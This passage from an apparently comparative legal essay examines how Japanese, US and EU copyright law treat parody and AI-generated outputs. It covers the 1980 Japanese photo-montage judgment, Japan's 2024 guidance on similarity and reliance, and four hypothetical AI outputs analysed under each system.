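The phrase about directly perceiving essential characteristics goes back to an earlier dispute over a photograph. Tomioka recounts in *The story of a former judge of the Patent Division* that the parodist Mad Amano reworked a picture by the photographer Shirakawa. The colour photograph showed six skiers coming down a wide snow slope, with tracks behind them and mountains in the background. It appeared in a ski album in 1967 and then, cropped, in an advertising calendar.

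Amano cropped the calendar picture further and turned it black and white. At the top of the slope, where the ski tracks begin, he placed a huge snow tyre from an advertisement, so that the tracks looked like its tread marks. He published the montage in his own photo album around January 1970 and in a magazine that June. Shirakawa sued for infringement of his moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection to a work and include the right to object to alterations, known as the right of integrity.

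The Tokyo High Court ruled for Amano in 1976. It considered the montage a separate work that parodied the photograph, criticising it and satirising modern life. The court accepted that Amano needed part of the photograph to make his point, and therefore treated the borrowing as a lawful quotation.

The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment upon the case concerning the meaning of citation* (March 28, 1980) reversed that ruling and sent the case back. The justices held that a quotation uses part of another work for a purpose such as introduction or criticism. The audience must be able to tell the quoting work clearly from the quoted one, and the quotation must be subordinate to the work that quotes it. A quotation must also respect the author's moral rights. Amano's montage contained all six skiers and part of the mountains, fused with the tyre into a single picture, and the justices did not accept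 that the photograph was subordinate. Neither his satirical purpose nor the acceptance of photo-montage as an art form changed this conclusion.

The justices accepted that Amano's montage expressed different ideas from the photograph, turning a real scene into an unreal one, and that it might be a creative work in its own right. Both points would have helped him in the United States. But he needed Shirakawa's consent because viewers could directly perceive the essential characteristics of the photograph in the montage. Even after *Warhol*, an American judge would have had to consider whether the montage commented on the photograph.

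### What parodists can do

A parody works only if people recognise its target. In the EU, that recognition supports a user's claim that a work is a parody or pastiche, but in Japan it helps the original's author prove infringement. The quotation exception does not solve this problem, because it suits a critic who prints a photograph beside an article, not an artist who merges two pictures into one.

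In a separate opinion, Justice Tamaki, who presided, did not deny the value of parody. He conceded that a parodist could hardly ever get the photographer's consent, and that a montage made from unrecognisable fragments would lose much of its point. But he thought judges could not override an author's moral rights without an explicit basis in the statute. He suggested that Amano could instead have taken his own photograph, imitating Shirakawa's as far as the parody required.

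This suggestion does not solve the problem, because if a restaged photograph is close enough for readers to recognise the original, they may well perceive its essential characteristics too, which would make it an adaptation under the 2001 definition. If it borrows only the idea of skiers on a slope, it is lawful, but the reader may miss the joke. Tamaki's argument that parliament has to supply the missing permission is stronger. The justices applied Japan's copyright statute of 1899. The present Act has its own provision on quotation, but it still has no parody exception and protects an author's right of integrity. Japan's large market in amateur comics that borrow manga characters depends heavily on copyright owners choosing not to object.

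### Similarity and reliance in AI outputs

The Japan Copyright Office says the government wanted to address concerns about generative AI without waiting for court precedents to accumulate. In the 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs' expert subcommittee said judges should test an AI output as they would a work made by hand. The copyright owner must prove similarity, meaning that people can directly perceive the essential characteristics of the earlier work in the output, and reliance, meaning that the maker drew on that work.

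An output that shows the illustrator's fox, with its torn ear and red scarf, would probably meet the similarity test, but one that shares only her watercolour style would not. Some members thought judges might need to reconsider how broadly to read "essential characteristics" now that AI has made creation so easy.

Reliance is harder to apply to AI. In a 1978 case about the song "One Rainy Night in Tokyo", the Supreme Court held that a composer who doesn't know an earlier song does not copy it, however alike the two may be. But an AI user may never have heard of a work that the model learned from. The subcommittee distinguished three situations:

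| Did the user know the work? | Was it in the training data? | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | Yes |
| No | Yes | Normally presumed |
| No | No | No, because the likeness is a coincidence |

The first situation includes users who type in a work's title or give the model a picture to rework. In September 2026 the publisher Shogakukan apologised for an illustration on its website Serai.jp. A freelance illustrator had fed ChatGPT a portrait on display at Okayama Castle without permission, then edited the output and delivered it, according to 梅林 (2026), *肖像画をChatGPTに読み込ませて出力→加工して納品 委託先による著作権侵害で、小学館「サライ.jp」が謝罪*. A copyright owner who cannot prove directly that a user knew the work can point to the user's opportunity to see it and the close similarity between the two works.

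The presumption in the second situation is more controversial. Ueno quotes a 2017 government committee report that set out both sides. If using AI ruled out reliance, people could use it to copy works without liability, or falsely say that they had used it. But a model may retain only abstract ideas from a work. If the work's presence in the training data were enough to establish reliance, AI users would largely lose the defence of independent creation, which could narrow freedom of expression. One lawyer suggested finding reliance only if the model retains the work's expression, which would require the kind of inquiry the Munich judges made into Suno's model.

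The 2024 subcommittee chose the presumption but allowed an exception. A user may defeat the presumption by showing that technical safeguards, such as an output filter, keep the model from producing the expression it learned. Some members thought a filter could show only that the user was not careless. The exception is also difficult to apply, because reliance matters only once the output resembles the earlier work, and that resemblance is itself evidence that the safeguard failed. The exception may help with short or simple works, where chance could plausibly explain the resemblance, but it is unlikely to help with a detailed illustration. Ueno says the circumstances in which it applies need further study.

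Japan's remedies reduce the risk for users who infringe unknowingly. A copyright owner can stop further use even if the user was not at fault, but can obtain damages only if the user acted intentionally or carelessly. Criminal penalties require intent. An innocent user may still have to pay the equivalent of a licence fee. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes that Japan has no statutory damages of the kind that Anthropic faced over its pirated library.

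Because reliance can depend on the training data, both sides need to know what it contained. Under the government's voluntary code of August 2026, an owner preparing legal proceedings may ask an AI company whether the web addresses of her works are in its data. A user whose output resembles an existing work may ask the same about that work. Companies may decline if they explain why. Checking web addresses can also miss copies of the same picture on other sites.

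### User or provider?

The subcommittee starts from the view that the person who operates the AI is responsible for an infringing output. But Japanese courts can also treat a company as the infringer if it controls the process that makes the copies. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court held that a company recording television programmes on machines under its control could be the maker of the copies, even though customers chose what to record. The US Second Circuit had reached the opposite result on similar facts in 2008.

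The subcommittee thought a court is more likely to hold an AI provider responsible if its model often produces infringing outputs, or if the provider knows such outputs are likely and does nothing to prevent them. It thought preventive measures make liability less likely, even if a user deliberately prompts the model for a copy and gets one. Some members thought the provider might in some cases physically make the copy itself, and its filters would then not protect it. Others noted that a provider could be liable for assisting the user's infringement.

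Filters therefore have clearer legal value in Japan than in the American dispute over Claude's lyrics. A Japanese provider reduces its risk by installing one and may also give its users an argument against a finding of reliance. The subcommittee thought that a court could order a provider it holds responsible to block certain prompts or outputs.

Judges do not have to follow this guidance. As of September 2026, Chambers reported that Japanese courts had made few, if any, decisions that directly assessed similarity in AI outputs.

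### Disputes over AI pictures

The best-known Japanese police case on AI images is about copyright protection for an AI output. Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works* reports that, as of November 20, 2025, police in Chiba, near Tokyo, had decided to refer a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of using someone else's AI-generated image without permission. He had put such images on book covers, according to the OECD's *First Copyright Violation Case Involving AI-Generated Images in Japan* (2025).

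Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the person who generated the image with Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model, had given it detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, and that the police concluded he owned a copyright in the result. Their conclusion does not bind a court. Under the 2024 guidance, the number of attempts does not matter in itself, but it can support a claim if the person studied each result and revised the instructions in response.

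Sai, an Osaka company that makes pictures of hair models with ChatGPT and other tools, is suing a salon in Chiba prefecture for ¥26 million, alleging that the salon reworked one of its pictures with AI and posted the result online. About 4,000 salons use Sai's pictures in advertisements and other material. The salon answers that its own AI-generated picture looks similar by chance, and that Sai's picture has no copyright because AI made it, according to Kansai TV's *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI “AI著作物”で前例なき裁判 文学賞も席巻 突きつけられた深刻な問い* (2026).

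Sai's harder task may be to show that it has a copyright at all. Its director described telling the software the purpose and mood of a picture, then the model's age, sex and origin, and then a hair colour such as pink. Under the guidance, such instructions may be no more than ideas, and Sai would have to point to more specific creative choices. If it can, the salon's defence of coincidence becomes weaker, because the pictures circulate widely in the trade and a salon could easily have seen them. The judge would then have to compare the two pictures for the details that Sai's staff created, since anyone may publish a portrait of a young woman with pink hair.

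## Four AI outputs under American, EU and Japanese law

Japanese courts have hardly begun to rule on AI outputs, and most of the important cases elsewhere are pending or under appeal. One way to compare the three systems anyway is to put the same four invented outputs through each of them:

1. A user asks a chatbot for the chorus of a hit song and gets all eight lines, with one word wrong.
2. A newspaper reports on its open website that a city will close its oldest bridge. That afternoon a user asks about the report. The chatbot fetches the 900-word article and gives its facts in 200 words of its own, in a different order and with a link.
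3. A user asks an image generator for Brack, a badger from a popular television cartoon, riding a night bus. The picture shows his yellow raincoat and single red boot, but no episode has a scene like it.
4. A user asks for a harbour in the style of a living illustrator. The picture has her pale watercolours and thin ink lines but matches none of her works in subject, composition or detail.

In each case the owner of the earlier work sues the company that runs the service. The company charges for the service and trained its model on the song, the cartoon and the illustrator's pictures. We assume that the court holds the company responsible for the output. American judges have not settled this point, and in Japan it depends on the circumstances.

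In the table, "settled" means a statute or a top court's ruling answers the question. "Likely" means existing law supports one answer, but no final ruling covers an AI output of this kind.

| Output and law | Does it take protected expression? | Defence or exception | What decides it | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorus, US | Yes | Fair use | It does the job of a licensed lyric site | Infringes (likely) | *Campbell*, *Warhol*; *Concord* pending |
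| Chorus, EU | Yes | Quotation or pastiche | No dialogue with the song | Infringes (likely) | *Mio*, *Pelham II*; Munich's OpenAI ruling, under appeal |
| Chorus, Japan | Yes | Quotation or Article 30-4 | People enjoy the words, and no other work surrounds them | Infringes (likely) | Article 30-4; 1980 photo-montage judgment |
| News answer, US | The answer does not, but the fetched copy does | Fair use, for the fetched copy | Purpose of the copy and lost readers | Answer lawful (likely), fetched copy undecided | Judge Stein's 2025 ruling on news summaries; section 107 |
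| News answer, EU | The answer does not, but the fetched copy does | None needed for a lawfully fetched copy, on Szpunar's view | How the software got the article | Lawful (likely) | Szpunar's opinion; judgment pending |
| News answer, Japan | The answer does not, but the fetched copy does | Article 30-4 | Whether the company wanted only the facts | Lawful (likely) | 2024 guidance; Perplexity suits pending |
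| Character, US | Yes | Fair use | No comment on the cartoon, and a market for licensed pictures | Infringes (likely) | *Warhol*; Midjourney case pending |
| Character, EU | Yes | Pastiche | Whether a new scene amounts to a dialogue | Undecided | *Pelham II* |
| Character, Japan | Yes | None fits | Viewers directly perceive the badger | Infringes (likely) | 2001 folk-song judgment |
| Style, US | No | None needed | Style is free | Lawful (settled) | Section 102 |
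| Style, EU | No | None needed | No recognisable creative element | Lawful (settled) | *Mio* |
| Style, Japan | No | None needed | Shares only a manner of painting | Lawful (settled) | 2001 folk-song judgment |

### Matching results

The chorus infringes in all three jurisdictions, but evidence that nobody would have paid for those eight lines could help the company in only some of them. In the United States, the company could try to prove this because market harm is part of fair use. In Japan, the evidence would not help, because no exception covers a chorus supplied for people to enjoy. In the EU, it would matter only if an exception already applied, because the three-step test only limits existing exceptions.

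The style picture is lawful in all three jurisdictions, but in the United States the illustrator could still use it against the company as evidence that training on her work diluted her market. In the *Kadrey* ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Chhabria thought such harm especially likely where people can get the AI versions for free. Bruni goes further and describes a loss she calls "value extraction", in which developers take the expressive value of works without renewing the incentives that produced them. Illustrators may well fear this loss, but this illustrator would still need to show lost sales or commissions. Szpunar and most of the Japanese experts probably would not count sales she lost to imitators of her style.

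### The news answer and the copy behind it

The chatbot's 200 words about the bridge are probably lawful in all three systems. The harder question is whether its software could lawfully copy the whole article to write them.

On the wording of summaries, the best American authority is Judge Stein's 2025 ruling on Mother Jones articles in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Most of the summaries he cleared were bulleted lists of facts. Diab (2026) examined the same summaries in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* and found it hard to see how they differ in form from what ChatGPT or Perplexity now produces.

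An answer described as a summary may still infringe, though. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same court, refused to dismiss publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries". According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), the publishers attached 75 examples, of which 50 were verbatim copies and the rest mixed copying with close paraphrase. Diab reports that one output reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with minor changes. The answer about the bridge is much closer to the summaries in Stein's case.

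Because the chatbot answered on the day of publication, the newspaper might also try a state-law claim for taking "hot news". The Supreme Court first recognised such a claim in 1918, for a news agency whose rival was selling its war reports. The Second Circuit keeps a narrow version. The publisher must show that the news loses value quickly, that the defendant is free-riding on its work, and that this threatens the existence of its service. Stein dismissed hot-news claims by The New York Times and the Daily News group in the same 2025 ruling. Free-riding means selling news as though one had gathered it oneself, but the prompts in the complaints had named the articles or quoted from them. The company could similarly point to the link in the bridge answer. An answer with no source would be easier to attack, though the newspaper would still have to prove the threat to its service's existence.

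Fair use therefore matters mainly for the fetched copy, and no American court has decided whether it applies. Diab thinks it often should, because a tool that consults many sources, finds a detail and answers follow-up questions transforms the search for information and does more than abridge. He compares it to the video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Sony's customers made the recordings at home, while here the company's own software copies the article. Under *Warhol*, judges must also look at the particular use, which here involved a single article and a single answer. Diab himself quotes the Copyright Office's view that retrieval is "less likely to be transformative" when it serves to summarise news articles. He accepts that fair use would be much harder to claim if users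 often stopped at a first answer that merely abridged the article. Someone who wants to know about a bridge probably stops there, although this answer, unlike the ones that worry him, borrows no wording.

On Szpunar's approach, an EU judge would instead examine how the software obtained the article. Szpunar treats the technical copies made during retrieval as lawful or infringing depending on the circumstances, and this newspaper had left its page open. Its loss of readers would not be enough by itself to establish infringement. In late November, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation at the Court of Justice.

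In Japan the outcome depends on the company's purpose, and the AI's answer is good evidence of that purpose. Lawyers there usually divide AI cases into a learning phase and a generation phase, but WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* warns that this division may not suit future systems. It already fits retrieval badly, because the software copies the article and writes the answer within seconds. If the answers regularly contain only facts, a judge can infer that the company copied the articles for their facts, and Article 30-4 then covers the copying too. An American judge could find the same answer lawful and still hold the company liable for copying the article to produce it.

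### The badger on the night bus

The three legal systems differ more on the character picture. An American court would probably find that it infringes, because Brack is distinctive enough to be protected in his own right and the bus ride doesn't comment on the cartoon. The closest pending case is the film studios' suit against Midjourney, which was still at the evidence-gathering stage in autumn 2026. On September 29 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

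Earlier in that case, Midjourney argued that if the studios were developing the same kind of AI, they were conceding that it makes something fundamentally new. The court rejected this because the first factor concerns what the defendant does with the work, as Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. But it ordered the studios to produce documents about AI pictures of their characters that they had approved for consumers, because these were relevant to market harm. If Brack's owner has licensed an official badger generator, a rival's badger pictures compete with it.

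The court also let the studios withhold prompts that they had tried but left out of their complaints. Tushnet objects that this makes it harder for a defendant to show how much effort it took to produce a copy. The ruling would not matter much for Brack, because the user got him by asking for him by name.

Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* raises a practical obstacle for the studios, which may have to litigate each output separately because the pictures vary. In the same article, the lawyer Randall McCarthy says an output may be only a stage in the user's work, since nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". That argument could help a user who turns the badger into a parody, but it is less helpful to the company, which has already delivered a recognisable Brack to a paying customer.

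The picture openly evokes the cartoon and differs noticeably from every episode, so the case in the EU depends on whether the picture engages in a recognisable dialogue with its source. Guadamuz's broad reading of the exception would help the company, since the unlikely setting could count as a playful tribute. A court that read the exception more narrowly could find that the bus ride merely repeats the character. Migliore notes that the structure of the test recalls American transformative use. But an American judge weighs the artist's contribution and the owner's losses together, while an EU judge first decides whether the picture fits the definition and then considers the owner's market under the three-step test. A company that sells thousands of badger pictures could still lose at that second stage.

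Japanese law is the strictest on paper. In a 1997 case about Popeye neckties, the Supreme Court held that copyright protects a comic's drawings and not its character as an abstract idea, so Brack's owner would base a claim on the cartoon's images. Viewers would directly perceive the essential characteristics of those images in the raincoat, the boot and the face. The new scene adds creativity, but the picture would still be an adaptation. The owner could easily prove reliance because the user asked for Brack by name.

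*Do We Need to Introduce Fair Use Regulations in Japan* explains that Japanese authors and publishers value their fans and do not always sue over fan works, even when the law would allow it. A company that sells made-to-order badgers cannot count on the same tolerance.

### When the user wants satire

In a different version of the request, the user wants a picture that makes fun of the show's sweetness. In the cartoon, Brack takes in every lost animal in the forest and never asks for anything. The generator draws Brack handing each sleeping animal an itemised bill for rent.

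The American result probably changes. The joke is about the cartoon and would not work without this badger, so the picture is the kind of parody favoured under *Campbell*. The EU result also becomes more certain. The picture easily meets the *Deckmyn* test for parody, so the company can rely on the parody exception and no longer needs to prove a pastiche. In Japan the picture still infringes, because viewers must recognise Brack to get the joke and there is no parody exception.

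The target of the joke also matters. Suppose the user wants to mock city landlords, and the generator draws Brack in a pinstriped suit, evicting human tenants from a tower block. Under *Campbell* this is satire, so the company would have to explain why it needed Brack rather than some other badger, and it would probably lose. An EU court would not require that explanation, because under *Deckmyn* a parody may mock something other than its source. The picture would therefore probably be lawful in the EU, unless it carried a discriminatory message or failed the three-step test. EU law would be more generous than American law in this case, even though its list of exceptions is closed and the American defence is open.

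Even for the rent bill, the company's position in the United States is weaker than the user's, because the joke was the user's idea. In the 1990s American courts held that commercial copy shops that printed course readers without permission could not rely on the students' educational purposes. A studio would cite those cases against a company that sells parodies to order. The company could answer that its generator drew the joke as well as copying the badger, while a copy shop adds nothing to the pages it prints.
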